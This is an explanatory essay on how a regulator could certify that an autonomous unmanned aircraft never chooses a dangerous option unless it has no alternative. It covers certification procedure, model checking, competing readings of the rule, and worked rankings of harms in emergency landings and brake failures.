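# Certifying that an autonomous unmanned aircraft avoids danger unless it has no alternative

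## What certifying an aircraft involves, and what was left to the pilot

An unmanned aircraft is designed to fly with no pilot on board. Someone on the ground may fly it by radio, or it may be autonomous, meaning that software makes some or all of the decisions a pilot would otherwise make. Before a civil aircraft of any substantial size can fly among other aircraft, a regulator normally has to certify it, which means finding, from the applicant's evidence, that it meets the requirements for its intended use. Autonomous aircraft are harder to certify because regulators have always relied on pilots for part of an aircraft's safety, especially for good judgement when something goes wrong.

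In *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances* (2013), Dennis, Fisher and colleagues suggested that a regulator might one day require software to exercise that judgement. Their example was a requirement that an autonomous machine "will never choose to do something dangerous unless it has no other option". They called this an ethical requirement, alongside technical ones (an aircraft must be able to fly at 10,000 feet) and legal ones (a car must carry visible registration markings).

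In one of their scenarios, an unmanned aircraft receives a low-fuel alert and cannot find a safe place to land. Its planning software returns three sites. The first is a field crossed by power lines, where the aircraft risks hitting something, damaging critical infrastructure and wrecking itself. The second is a field with people in it, and the third is an empty public road, which also counts as critical infrastructure. All three landings would break the British low-flying rule, which keeps aircraft at least 500 feet from people, vehicles and structures, so a program written only to obey the rules of flight could not choose any of them. A human pilot would pick a site, and few people would object to the breach. The 2013 rule also allows a dangerous landing, but only if there was no safe one. Its wording leaves several questions open, including whether a safe field that the software overlooked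 counts as an "option".

### How a regulator approves a design

*Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) defines certification as an independent body's determination that a system complies with the regulations, and describes this assessment as legal rather than scientific. The regulator establishes that the applicant has met a list of requirements, not that the aircraft is safe in an absolute sense, so what certification shows about safety depends largely on those requirements.

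The American procedure is in *Certification Procedures for Products and Articles*, part of the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations. Any interested person may apply to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), though in practice the applicant is usually the manufacturer. The applicant must show compliance with every applicable requirement, explain to the FAA how it showed this, and provide a statement certifying that it has complied. It submits test reports, computations and the "type design", which consists of the drawings, specifications, materials, manufacturing processes and limitations that define the aircraft. The applicant carries out the inspections and tests, and must let the FAA carry out any of its own.

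The FAA must then make two findings. The first is that the design meets the airworthiness requirements, or that something compensates for each shortfall and provides an equivalent level of safety. The second, a catch-all, is that no feature makes the aircraft unsafe for the category in question. If the FAA makes both findings, the applicant is entitled to a type certificate, which approves a design rather than a particular aircraft.

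Britain's Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) has worked in much the same way. The CAA's *Unmanned Aircraft System Operations in UK Airspace* (2015) sets out a certification process for aircraft above 150 kg. Early in that process, the company and the CAA's specialists agree the "certification basis", meaning which requirements apply and how the company will demonstrate that it meets each of them. They start from the existing rules for the nearest kind of aircraft, delete what is irrelevant and write new material where nothing fits. For instance, the rules for very light aeroplanes might suit the structure of a simple fixed-wing unmanned aircraft, but they do not cover the sophisticated command and flight control system it may need, so the applicant borrows from the rules for larger aeroplanes. The FAA has a comparable power to write "special conditions" for novel features. A requirement about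 dangerous choices would presumably have to be added in one of these ways, since the older rules were written on the assumption that there would be a pilot.

In 2015 the CAA did not require a type certificate for aircraft of 150 kg or less and relied on a safety case from the operator. The *Alauda Airspeeder Mk II Safety Recommendation Document* describes a weakness in this approach. The operator of this unmanned aircraft had identified 16 hazards with potentially catastrophic outcomes and given each a mitigation that reduced the risk to a level the CAA considered acceptable. But the mitigations depended on the aircraft's systems being airworthy, and the CAA's guidance did not require anyone to evaluate those systems in detail. The investigators recommended that it should. A claim that software will choose well in an emergency is the same kind of mitigation, so its value depends on how closely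 the software has been evaluated.

None of this certification covers the pilot. An aircraft that flies internationally needs its own certificate of airworthiness, based on the approved type design. It also needs a qualified and licensed crew, but individual people hold those licences. Webster, Fisher and colleagues point out in *Formal Methods for the Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems* that the manufacturer of a manned aircraft does not have to deal with certifying the pilot.

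The two approvals also rest on different sorts of evidence. Engineers can take a design apart, and every aircraft built to it should behave alike. An examiner cannot inspect a pilot that way, and instead watches the candidate fly, asks questions, and infers the rest from training, experience and the fact that the candidate is a human being who wants to get home safely. As Dennis and colleagues point out, everyone assumes without testing that the pilot of a civilian aircraft does not intend to commit murder with it. They say regulators have little choice but to make such assumptions because human behaviour is opaque.

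### What the pilot was trusted to do

The law gives pilots considerable discretion. The eCFR's *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command* makes that pilot the final authority on the operation of the aircraft. In an emergency that requires immediate action, the pilot may deviate from any of the general operating rules to the extent the emergency requires. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 923/2012* (2012) also gives the pilot in command final authority. The eCFR's *In-flight emergency* extends the American emergency power to the remote pilot of a small unmanned aircraft, so a person still has the discretion, even when that person is on the ground. These provisions do not specify which rule to break in which emergency, and leave that decision to the pilot.

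Pilots must also interpret the rules they obey. When Webster and colleagues tried to translate some of the British Rules of the Air into formal logic, they found the text, then around 15,000 words long, imprecise and ambiguous. Some rules depend on notions such as likelihood or the other pilot's intention. Others can conflict. For example, two aircraft approaching head-on must each turn right, but an aircraft near an aerodrome must make all its turns to the left unless told otherwise, and both rules can apply at once. Many rules of the form "in situation A, do B" also have an unstated exception for cases where B looks likely to cause a serious problem.

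Aviators use the word "airmanship" for the ability to handle all this. In *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Model Checking and Simulation*, Webster, Cameron and colleagues use it for behaviour that is expected of a competent pilot but not necessarily contained in the Rules of the Air. Examples include checking the fuel and the aircraft's systems before take-off, and diverting when new information about the weather comes in. Sometimes airmanship means deliberately breaking a rule because obeying it would be more dangerous. According to Dennis and colleagues, society expects a pilot to disregard the Rules of the Air if necessary to preserve human life.

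That last expectation is not universal, even in transport, so a programmer cannot safely assume it, and somebody has to decide which rules can be overridden and by what. Fisher and colleagues note that, when they wrote, German law did not let drivers exceed the speed limit even in life-threatening situations, on the argument that one may not endanger one person to save another.

### What changes without a pilot on board

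When an aircraft has no pilot on board, equipment must perform the functions that the regulations left to the pilot, and Webster and colleagues conclude that the applicant must now get those functions certificated too. This adds work, because the skill and judgement expected of a pilot have to be written as a specification. However, a program is much easier to inspect than a person, and engineers can build it to meet a requirement. If they get it wrong, there is less to fall back on, because the threat of punishment, which helps keep people within ethical bounds, has no effect on a machine. Dennis and colleagues therefore argue for building the ethical constraint into the way the machine makes choices.

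Under early British guidance, an unmanned aircraft had to be no less safe than a manned one, equivalent to it in behaviour, and transparent to other airspace users. In the CAA's 2015 edition, being no less safe meant creating no greater hazard to people or property than a manned aircraft of equivalent class. Equivalence meant complying with the rules and procedures for manned aircraft to the same degree. Transparency meant, among other things, that an autonomous aircraft would respond to an air traffic controller's instruction in the same way, and as quickly, as a pilot would. The CAA also wanted the decision-making functions to handle the same range of emergencies as manned aircraft. It has since revised the guidance, and CAA (2024) lists version 9.2 as current. Equivalence is hard to achieve because good pilots occasionally break the rules, so software that never did so would not be equivalent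 to them, though software that broke the rules freely would be worse.

The CAA noted in its guidance that all civil aviation standards assume a competent person can take direct control within a few seconds, and it kept every unmanned aircraft under the command of a remote pilot. But radio links fail, and an aircraft heading for a hillside may not have time for a signal to reach the ground and come back. The CAA accepted that the aircraft might then need systems with full authority to act, and the 2013 rule would apply in those cases.

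### The parts of the aircraft

An autonomous aircraft's sensing system consists of the instruments and software that report fuel, position, nearby aircraft and the like. Its planner generates the courses of action open to the aircraft, called options, and in the Liverpool design it labels each option with the harms it risks. The decision program chooses an option, and flight control carries it out by adjusting the engine and control surfaces.

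In the low-fuel landing, the fuel sensor reports a level, and the decision program registers that fuel is low and requests landing sites from the planner. The planner returns three labelled options, the decision program selects one, and flight control flies it. Much detail is lost along the way. For example, a sensor might measure another aircraft at 541.2 feet, on a heading of 220.8 degrees at 161.3 knots, and the decision program might receive only the statement that separation is safe.

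The Liverpool researchers concentrated on the decision program because regulators already know flight control well from manned aircraft. But the rule applies to the whole aircraft, and even a flawless decision program will still pick a dangerous landing if the planner's options don't include the safe one.

Engineers distinguish verification, which checks whether such a system meets its specification, from validation, which checks whether the specification describes what people wanted. A program that never flew within 500 feet of anything on the ground would pass verification against the low-flying rule. It would fail validation, because it would not land at any of the three landing sites and would run out of fuel above them.

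An applicant can bring several kinds of evidence to either question. A proof can show that a program has a stated property in every situation included in a given model of its surroundings. Simulation shows how the aircraft would behave in many staged situations, including ones too dangerous or expensive to fly, provided the simulator is accurate. Flight tests show how the actual aircraft and its sensors performed in the weather on the days it flew. Once a fleet is in service, its record shows how often failures occur. A process review examines how the company designs, builds and checks its products, and gives grounds for thinking that it catches its own mistakes.

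Flight tests and service records are weaker evidence than usual for a rule about last resorts. Aircraft seldom run short of fuel with no safe field in reach, and nobody will stage that emergency with people in the field. Much of the evidence therefore has to come from proof and simulation.

### Rational agents and model checking

Proof requires a decision program that people can reason about. The simplest kind is a list of reflexes, such as "if an aircraft is approaching head-on, turn right". The Liverpool researchers preferred a rational agent, a program written in terms of beliefs, goals and plans. A belief is a stored statement, for example that fuel is low. A goal is a state the program is meant to bring about, such as being on the ground. A plan is a series of steps with a trigger and a condition on the current beliefs and goals. Webster and colleagues say these terms are metaphorical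 and don't imply that the software has beliefs in the human sense.

The advantage is that an investigator can see the reason for a choice. Fisher and colleagues give the example of a car that breaks the speed limit. It may have stored the wrong limit, or it may have concluded that speeding was the only way to avoid a crash. The behaviour is the same in both cases, but a regulator would want to treat them quite differently. The same applies to an aircraft that lands on a road.

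*Towards Moral Autonomous Systems*, by Charisi, Dennis and colleagues (2017), adds that such explicit rules allow engineers to verify a system before anyone uses it. They concede that these methods suit limited domains in which designers can predict the context of a decision. This is a limitation in emergencies.

Model checking is an automatic search of every state that a program can reach, to see whether a stated property ever fails. Take a toy program with two states. In the first the aircraft is waiting and has no clearance to taxi. In the second it is taxiing and has clearance. At each step the control tower either sends clearance or sends nothing, and this little account of the tower is the environment model. The property to check is

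□(taxiing → clearance)

where the box means "at every moment from now on" and the arrow means "if the first is true, so is the second".

The checker begins in the waiting state, where the property holds because the aircraft is not taxiing. If the tower sends nothing, the program stays in that state, which the checker has already examined. If the tower sends clearance, the program moves to the taxiing state, where the property also holds. The search ends there because no message leads to a new state. It has covered a tower that replies at once, after ten thousand silent steps, or never, which no finite number of test runs could do.

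If the tower can also withdraw clearance and the programmer made no provision for this, a third state becomes reachable, in which the aircraft is taxiing without clearance. The checker stops there and outputs the path that led to it: waiting, clearance, taxiing, withdrawal. The first check was correct, but it did not cover withdrawals because the environment model did not include any.

Putting everything into the environment model would create too many states to check. Each additional yes-or-no fact can double the number of states, so ten such facts give up to 1,024 and thirty give up to more than a billion. Engineers who check aircraft software this way therefore keep the environment model as small as they dare.

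## Writing the rule so that an aircraft can pass or fail it

A model checker can only check a property that is stated exactly, and the 2013 rule is not exact enough. Taken literally, it forbids the landings it was meant to allow. If an aircraft has only three landing sites and all are dangerous, it has another option whichever site it picks, so any landing would break the rule. Dennis and colleagues evidently meant "no safe option", but even with that change, a manufacturer and a regulator could disagree about what counts as dangerous, as an option or as choosing.

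### Dangerous, option, choose

The 2013 paper starts from four things the aircraft should not harm: people, animals, itself and property. Each phase of flight needs its own list of concrete concerns, because moving ten metres to the left may endanger people when the aircraft is on the ground but not when it is in the air. The rule also covers damage to the aircraft that would not ordinarily be called dangerous, such as scraping its belly in a deserted field.

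Deciding how likely the harm has to be is harder. The planner's labels in the Liverpool prototype show what an option "risks", but the paper gives no figure for how large the risk must be. Any landing has some chance of hitting somebody, so without a cut-off a cautious planner would label every option dangerous, and the rule would then permit any of them.

In *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour*, Sogokon, Yuksek and colleagues (2023) point out that aviation standards often express risk as a rate, such as deaths per 100,000 flight hours. A decision program needs a figure for one landing, so somebody has to convert the rate, which describes many aircraft over a long period. They also describe a similar problem with German traffic law, which forbids an overtaking driver to endanger anyone coming up behind. The researchers who put that rule into logic had to define "endangered" themselves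 before they could check anything against it.

It is hard to decide whether an "option" has to be known to the aircraft. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, imagines a man, Chris, who leaves his office for the restroom, not suspecting that a hungry bear is roaming the hallway. In Huemer's terms, Chris has an objective reason to avoid the hallway but no subjective one. Similarly, an aircraft that has overlooked a field has an objective reason to turn towards it, but nothing in its beliefs would make it do so. The prototype counts as options only the plans its planner returns, except those the program has already tried for the same goal. It would therefore exclude a site it had approached and abandoned, even if the obstruction had since moved.

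"Choose" has to include continuing on the current course. Otherwise, an aircraft that failed to decide until it ran out of fuel would pass the rule, because it would never have chosen anything dangerous. Dennis and colleagues count continuing as a choice in an example where an aircraft's brakes fail as it lines up on a runway while a manned aircraft crosses ahead. The planner lists "continue straight on" as an option, labelled with the risk of collision, alongside turning left and turning right. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (Dennis and Fisher, 2024) includes the same point in its definition of an ethical principle, which an agent must not "allow or cause" to be broken.

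To be usable, the rule must also state when the program compares its options, for instance at every alert and every few minutes in between. The prototype ranks options by harm only when it has no ordinary plan left or a plan has failed, and it assumes that ordinary plans are acceptable. An aircraft could therefore follow a series of lawful plans into a region with nowhere safe to land, and the rule would begin to apply only there.

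### Three readings of "no other option"

Suppose the aircraft short of fuel lands on the empty road, and investigators later find a flat, deserted field four miles away behind a ridge. Whether the aircraft broke the rule depends on how the regulator interprets it.

If the rule requires that no safer option actually existed, the aircraft failed. Most of the public would probably read it this way. The evidence then has to cover the land as well as the software, including which fields the aircraft could have reached on its remaining fuel, whether they were clear that afternoon, and whether the sensors and planner could have found them. A proof about the decision program can't settle these questions. Even a well-designed aircraft will sometimes fail through bad luck, so a regulator who adopted this reading would have to decide how often to allow that.

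If the rule means that the aircraft had no safer option among its beliefs, the aircraft passed, because its beliefs did not include the field. Model checking suits this reading. *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2016), the journal version of the 2013 work, states that the program executes the most ethical available plan "to the best of its beliefs". In workshop slides, Fisher describes verification of a rational agent as showing what the system tries to do and why, rather than what it does. *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2020) adds that such checks assume the sensors are correct. However, this reading rewards ignorance, because an aircraft whose planner only ever returned one landing site would always pass.

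The regulator might instead ask whether a competent pilot would have found something safer. This test suits a rule meant to replace a pilot's judgement, and an aircraft would fail it for searching poorly but not for being unlucky. To apply it, assessors could give qualified pilots and the aircraft's software the same simulated emergencies and record which fields each finds. But pilots differ, so the regulator would have to decide whether the aircraft fails if it misses a field that one pilot in ten spotted, or only if nine in ten did. It would also have to decide what the pilots can see, because they will find different fields from a cockpit window than from a camera feed. Sogokon and colleagues note that requirements that refer to a human operator of a certain skill cannot currently be expressed in formal logic, so an applicant could not prove that its aircraft meets this one, as it could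 with a requirement about beliefs.

The reading about beliefs is the sensible one for the decision program because it concerns only what the program does with the options it has. A separate requirement is needed for the search for options, and the obvious benchmark is a competent pilot.

### When every option is dangerous

None of these readings helps with the low-fuel landing, because all three sites are dangerous. The exception therefore applies, and the rule permits landing at any of them. The aircraft could land among people and still comply, even if there is an empty road beside it.

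A stricter rule would not fix this. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (Dennis and Fisher, 2018) describes the "ethical governor" that Ronald Arkin's group at Georgia Tech designed for autonomous weapons. The governor vetoes any proposed use of lethal force that violates a prohibition or leaves an obligation unfulfilled. An outright veto makes sense for a weapon, which can hold its fire, but an aircraft running out of fuel has to come down somewhere. If its software vetoes all three sites, it will come down in a place nobody chose. *Formal Raising* (2026) describes later work in which Ghosh and Smith sort actions into obligatory, permissible and forbidden, using an unmanned aircraft as the case study. They also allow for changes of context. Without some such allowance, classifying landings as forbidden does not help when every available landing is forbidden.

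Dennis and colleagues treat each concern as a soft constraint, which the program may violate if every alternative is at least as bad. To compare the alternatives, the program needs a ranking of the concerns, called the order of harms, which people have to supply.

Dennis and colleagues compare their ranking to an older idea from philosophy, the contrary-to-duty obligation, which arises only once someone has broken another duty. If you must not land near people, and you do, you may then have a duty to warn them. They say their ranking differs because all its concerns apply all the time. If the duty to spare the aircraft arose only after the aircraft had put people at risk, nothing would require the program to avoid wrecking the aircraft in a landing that endangered nobody. But a ranking of landing sites does not make the aircraft broadcast a warning as it descends towards a road, so a regulator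 that wants a warning has to write it as a separate duty.

### The order on options

In the 2013 paper, each concern has a rank, and a higher number means a worse violation. Let S₁ and S₂ be the sets of concerns that options 1 and 2 violate. Under the paper's definition, option 1 is better than option 2 if either of two clauses holds.

The first clause is meant to compare the worst concern on each side. As printed, it requires a concern in S₂ that outranks every concern in S₂, which is impossible because the concern would have to outrank itself. The clause should evidently require a concern in S₂ that outranks every concern in S₁, meaning that the worst thing about option 2 is worse than anything about option 1.

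The other clause breaks ties by counting violations. Option 1 is better if it violates fewer concerns than option 2 at some rank, and the violations at all higher ranks match one for one. If neither option is better under either clause, the two are equally good and the program may take either.

A simpler way to apply all this is to count each option's violations at every rank and compare the counts from the worst rank down. The option with fewer violations at the first rank where the counts differ is preferred. This procedure also covers the case that the misprinted clause was meant for, because an option whose worst concern is less serious has a count of zero at the rank where the other has at least one. The misprint therefore does no harm, though it would be awkward in a certification document.

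Dennis restates the order in plain words in *Explicitly Ethical Agent Reasoning*, a set of slides summarising the 2016 article. One plan is worse than another if the worst concern that only it violates is more serious than the worst that only the other violates. This confirms the evident meaning of the misprinted clause. The tie-break in the slides is different, however, because when the worst concerns are equally bad, the plan that violates more concerns in total is worse.

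The two versions can disagree when different concerns share a rank, as two do in one of the 2013 scenarios. Suppose option A violates one concern of rank 4 and two of rank 1, while option B violates a different concern of rank 4 and one of rank 3. Comparing violations rank by rank from the top favours A, because the options tie at rank 4 and only B has a violation at rank 3. Comparing total violations favours B, which has two to A's three. The slides are only a summary for an audience, but if an applicant used one version in the specification and the other in the program, the aircraft would fail the specification whenever the two disagreed.

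It needs to be equally clear whether a higher number means a worse outcome. In the brake-failure example, the paper's text gives damage to the aircraft itself rank 1 and a collision with a manned aircraft rank 4, but the program listing a page later reverses the two ranks. If a higher number still means a worse outcome, an aircraft using the listing's ranks would continue straight into the manned aircraft. The listing is presumably mistaken, since the paper reports that the prototype turned left.

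### The low-fuel landing worked through

The table gives the number of concerns that each landing site violates at each rank.

| Landing site | People (5) | Critical infrastructure (4) | Objects on the ground (3) | 500-foot rule (2) | Own aircraft (1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Field with power lines | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Field with people | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Empty public road | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

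Only the field with people has a violation at rank 5, so the program eliminates it. The road and the power-line field tie at rank 4. At rank 3, the power-line field has a violation and the road has none, so the program chooses the road without checking the lower ranks.

In their 2024 paper, Dennis and Fisher add an empty field, which violates nothing. Its row would be all zeros, which ranks above any row containing a one. The order therefore includes the original rule as a special case, because an aircraft that follows the order never takes a dangerous option when it has a harmless one.

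Suppose there is a 1 in 20 chance that a car is on the road, hidden by a bend or by trees. If the planner leaves the concern about people off the road's label, the row stays the same and the road is still the best option, as it would be if no car could be there. If the planner adds the concern, the road has violations at ranks 5, 4 and 2, and drops from best to worst. The power-line field is then the best option, and even the field with people beats the road, because the two are equal at rank 5 and the road has an extra violation at rank 4. A small chance of hitting one car therefore counts as worse than landing among people who are known to be there, and it would even if the chance were one in a million.

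The order also doesn't reflect how bad a violation is, since it considers only whether an option violates a concern, as Dennis and colleagues say. A field with one person walking a dog and a field with a school sports day therefore get identical rows.

In 2018, Dennis and Fisher listed several questions as unresolved, including whether ethical features need labels for severity and uncertainty. Dennis's slides still list risk and uncertainty among the questions for future work.

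### Ranking, expected harm and thresholds

The usual way to take probability into account is to minimise expected harm. For each option, multiply the harm of every possible outcome by its probability and add up the results:

expected harm of A = Σ Pr(outcome | A) × harm(outcome)

In an invented example of the low-fuel landing, hitting someone counts as 1,000 units of harm, the property damage in the power-line field as 100, and the damage to the road as 10. The chance of hitting someone is 1 in 2 in the field with people, 1 in 20 on the road, and zero under the power lines. The expected harms are then 500 for the field with people, 60 for the road and 100 for the power lines. The road has the lowest expected harm as long as the chance of hitting someone there is below 9 per cent. Choosing by expected harm is much more like what a thoughtful pilot would do.

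The drawback is that somebody has to decide how much each kind of harm counts. With these figures, ten wrecked power lines are as bad as one person hit. If hitting someone counts as 5,000 units instead, the road scores 260 and the power lines become the better choice. A regulator would have to defend the figure in public, and a small change to it can reverse the aircraft's choice. Expected harm also handles rare, severe outcomes badly. *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) warns that an average can hide them, but a tiny chance of enormous harm can also dominate the sum. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* treats this second problem as one for every school of ethics, not only for those that add up consequences.

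A strict ranking avoids the exchange rate. It needs no probabilities, which the aircraft may not have in an emergency, and anyone can see the reason for a choice in the table. A ranking is also easier to check. Dennis and Fisher argued in 2018 that numerical optimisation over several objectives makes a system harder to scrutinise and verify. They cite a robot from the Bristol Robotics Lab that scored its options with a weighted sum. To verify it, researchers first converted the scores into logical comparisons of who would be hurt and how badly.

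Strict priority is hard to apply to risks. For a death to outweigh any number of headaches, an expected-harm calculation must treat its harm as infinite. *How to Model Lexical Priority* (Smith, 2025) illustrates the problem with a doctor choosing among three drugs that all cure a fatal disease but have a 0.2, 0.01 and 0.00000001 chance of causing a fatal reaction. Any of these chances multiplied by infinity is still infinity, so the calculation rates the three drugs as equal, although the doctor should clearly give the last one.

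Smith's remedy builds on work by the philosopher Chad Lee-Stronach. It first puts harms on separate scales, so that the doctor compares the chances of death before anything else. This leads the doctor to the right drug, but by itself it would also forbid a short drive to get painkillers for a friend, since driving carries a slight risk of killing someone. Smith therefore lets the decision-maker ignore risks that are small enough.

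That introduces a threshold, and Huemer argues that a believer in strict priority has no satisfactory way to set one. If any chance of violating the higher duty rules an action out, almost everything is forbidden. If only certainty rules it out, the duty never applies. If the line is somewhere in between, two actions that are each acceptable can be unacceptable together. Say a regulator allows at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of hitting someone in any one landing. Two landings at 0.9 in 1,000 each would comply, but the chance of hitting someone in at least one of them is about 1.8 in 1,000. The objection is serious, but a regulator is better able to answer it than a moral philosopher is, because a regulator can limit the risk per flight hour across a fleet as well as the risk of a single choice.

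Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty*, has worked out how to combine thresholds with a ranking. Each rule keeps its place in the order, and gets a measure of risk ρ and a tolerated level γ. What counts against an option is only the excess:

excess risk = max(ρ − γ, 0)

The worked example is a driverless car travelling at 15 metres per second towards pedestrians on a pavement 25 metres ahead. If it keeps its speed, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that someone steps into its path. Slowing gently would make a collision less severe but raise the chance of one to 1 in 100, because some pedestrians would take it as an invitation to cross. Stopping hard or moving over by a metre would remove the risk. Avoiding collisions ranks highest, then staying in lane, then traffic flow and comfort. If the car is allowed a 1 in 1,000 chance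 of collision, it keeps its speed, since that breaks no other rule. If the limit is lower, it stops or moves over, depending on how far it may stray from its lane.

In the low-fuel landing, a tolerance of 1 in 10 for hitting people would permit the road, where there may be a car, and the road would then be chosen at rank 3 as before. A tolerance of 1 in 100 would rule it out in favour of the power lines. The regulator has to set a tolerance for each concern, but does not have to say how many power lines equal a life. The drawback is that every option below the tolerance counts as equally safe. An aircraft with a limit of 1 in 100 would treat a landing at 1 in 200 the same as one at one in a million, and might choose the riskier one to spare its undercarriage, which would surprise someone who had read only the original rule.

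For certification, a ranking with thresholds looks like the best of these methods, since regulators already work with tolerated levels of risk. The rule might then read: *at every alert, and at fixed intervals between alerts, the decision program compares the excess risk of all its options, including carrying on, starting with the worst concern, and takes an option that no other beats.* An aircraft can pass or fail this rule, but the rule depends more on the planner, which now has to supply probabilities instead of labels. If the limit were 1 in 100, and the planner reported a 1 in 200 chance of a car on a road where the true chance was 1 in 20, a faultless decision program would land there.

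## Setting the order of harms and testing that it is the intended one

People have to supply the order of harms, but Dennis and colleagues do not say which people. A mistake in the order is hard to notice later, because a decision program can follow a wrong order perfectly.

### General and concrete concerns

The 2013 paper ranks its four general concerns from worst to least bad: harm to people, harm to animals, damage to the aircraft and damage to property. For each phase of flight, it translates these into concrete concerns, which are observable outcomes that would count as one of the harms. When an aircraft lines up for take-off, for example, "do not damage property" becomes "do not collide with airport hardware". "Do not harm people" becomes two concerns, one about people on the ground and one about manned aircraft.

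This translation takes judgement. Dennis and Fisher remarked in 2018 that the prototype treats collisions with people and collisions with aircraft as separate concerns, although both are about safety, and that researchers lack a good account of what should count as a single concern. Some concrete concerns, such as the 500-foot rule, don't come from any of the four general ones. Animals are second in the general order but appear in none of the paper's three scenarios, even though one is about landing in fields.

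The brake-failure and low-fuel lists also depart from the general order, because both rank damage to property as worse than damage to the aircraft itself. The paper describes a concrete ranking as a refinement of the general one, which should rule out such reversals. This reversal can reasonably be defended, since the operator chose to risk its own aircraft, whereas runway lights belong to somebody else and other pilots rely on them. But the paper doesn't make that argument, and a regulator would need to know whether the reversal was deliberate.

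The level of detail in the list of harms can change where the aircraft lands. When Dennis and Fisher returned to the low-fuel landing in 2024, they labelled the sites with general concerns only. Under those labels, the power-line field and the empty road both count as property damage, so the program may choose either. The concrete list from 2013 separates critical infrastructure from other objects on the ground, so the program chooses the road.

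### Who should set the order

Charisi and colleagues say that ethical requirements could come from regulators or standards bodies, designers, or users. For a civil aircraft, the realistic sources are the applicant, the aviation regulator, the legislature and the people the aircraft might hit.

The applicant knows the aircraft best and has to write the list anyway, but it also has its own interests to protect. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment with the planning software of nuTonomy, a self-driving car company. Two vehicles suddenly appeared about 12 metres ahead of a car travelling at 9.5 metres per second, one in the opposite lane and one coming the wrong way in the car's own lane. The car was too close to stop. When the ranking treated all collisions alike, the car swerved and hit the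 vehicle in the opposite lane, because that left more room to brake and made the impact slower. The car instead stayed in its lane and hit the oncoming vehicle at a higher speed when the ranking treated collisions that would be its own fault as worse than others. A manufacturer that pays for at-fault collisions has an obvious reason to prefer the second ranking. That ranking can also be defended on the grounds that the driver in the opposite lane has done nothing wrong, but the manufacturer is the wrong party to weigh such arguments.

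A regulator can impose the same ranking on every manufacturer, so that two makes of aircraft behave alike in the same emergency. It can also consult pilots and engineers who understand what each phase of flight involves. But officials with expertise in brakes and flight controls have no special authority on whose safety comes first. Standards bodies have also been wary of settling such questions. According to Charisi and colleagues, the British standard on robot ethics, BS 8611, identifies the issues that need an ethical decision but does not prescribe the answers.

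Elected politicians do have that authority. Charisi and colleagues report that Germany's transport ministry announced a basic policy for car designers. Under it, cars should damage property rather than injure people and must not classify people by age or size, and the manufacturer is liable. A policy like this is short enough to debate in public but too coarse to determine how an aircraft should act. It would not settle whether an aircraft without brakes should risk hitting a person on foot or a manned aircraft.

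The people under the flight path have the strongest claim to be consulted, because they bear the risk and usually get nothing in return. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) sets out a process in which users, lawyers, ethicists, regulators and developers work from broad principles down to specific rules. *The Runtime Dimension of Ethics in Self-Adaptive Systems* (2026), whose running example is a drone that monitors the environment, argues that self-adaptive systems should negotiate ethical preferences with people during operation, within fixed limits, because preferences vary with the person and the context. Such negotiation might work when a drone needs to cross a garden, but not when an aircraft runs out of fuel above people in a field.

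Consultation will not produce agreement on everything. Dennis and Fisher cite the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless somebody diverts it towards one other person. Populations disagree about many versions of the problem, and small changes in the wording change people's answers. If a regulator settled its ranking by survey, the people who wrote the questions could therefore influence the ranking through their choice of wording.

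Regulators and manufacturers should probably divide the work, as Censi and colleagues propose for cars. They argue that national or global regulations should fix the priorities that concern safety and liability, after public debate, and that manufacturers should fill in the rest. They estimate that covering all the driving rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200 rules but only about a dozen priority groups, which is few enough for the public to reasonably debate.

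They also prove that a manufacturer can fill in the rest of the ranking and keep every strict preference between outcomes in the regulator's version, provided it makes only three kinds of change. It may rank two rules that the regulator left unranked, merge rules of equal rank into a single score, or add new rules below all the existing ones.

For aircraft, the legislature could put people before property and decide whether the software may distinguish between people. The regulator could then rank the concrete harms to people in each phase of flight, and the applicant could rank damage to its undercarriage against damage to a runway light. Calinescu and colleagues regard cancelling the project as a good outcome if the parties can't agree on the upper ranks. A regulator could instead approve the aircraft only for routes where the disputed choice is very unlikely to arise.

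### The brake-failure example

The agreed order of harms must also be entered correctly. In the 2013 brake-failure scenario, the aircraft has a manned aircraft crossing ahead, runway lights on both sides, and a member of the airport staff who has strayed onto the ground to its right. The table compares the ranks in the paper's text with the reversed ranks in its printed program listing.

| Option | What it risks | Ranks in the text | Ranks in the listing |
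|---|---|---|---|
| Turn left | Own aircraft, runway lights | 1, 2 | 4, 3 |
| Turn right | Own aircraft, member of staff | 1, 3 | 4, 2 |
| Continue straight on | Manned aircraft | 4 | 1 |

With the ranks in the text, only going straight on has a violation at rank 4, the worst, so it comes last. Turning right has a violation at rank 3 and turning left does not, so the aircraft turns left.

With the ranks in the listing, the aircraft would continue straight into the manned aircraft, because both turns have a violation at rank 4 and going straight on has none. If it could not go straight on, it would turn right towards the member of staff, because the left turn has a violation at rank 3 and the right turn does not. The listing reverses the whole order, but the aircraft would still follow its ranking throughout, so a proof that the program follows its ranking would succeed with either set of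 numbers.

This is a slip in a printed listing, not a result from the tested program. The listing for another scenario on the same page is numbered correctly, with a collision between aircraft at rank 4. Still, the direction of a ranking is easy to get wrong. Dennis and Fisher (2024) write the general order as f₄ > f₃ > f₂ > f₁, where f₄ is property and f₁ is people. The ">" means "less bad to violate", but a programmer could easily take it to mean "more important". Charisi and colleagues describe the German policy as "property damage takes always precedence over personal injury", which could be read as the opposite of what the ministry presumably meant. An applicant would do better to write "hitting a person is worse than hitting a runway light" in full.

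### The smart home that would not evacuate

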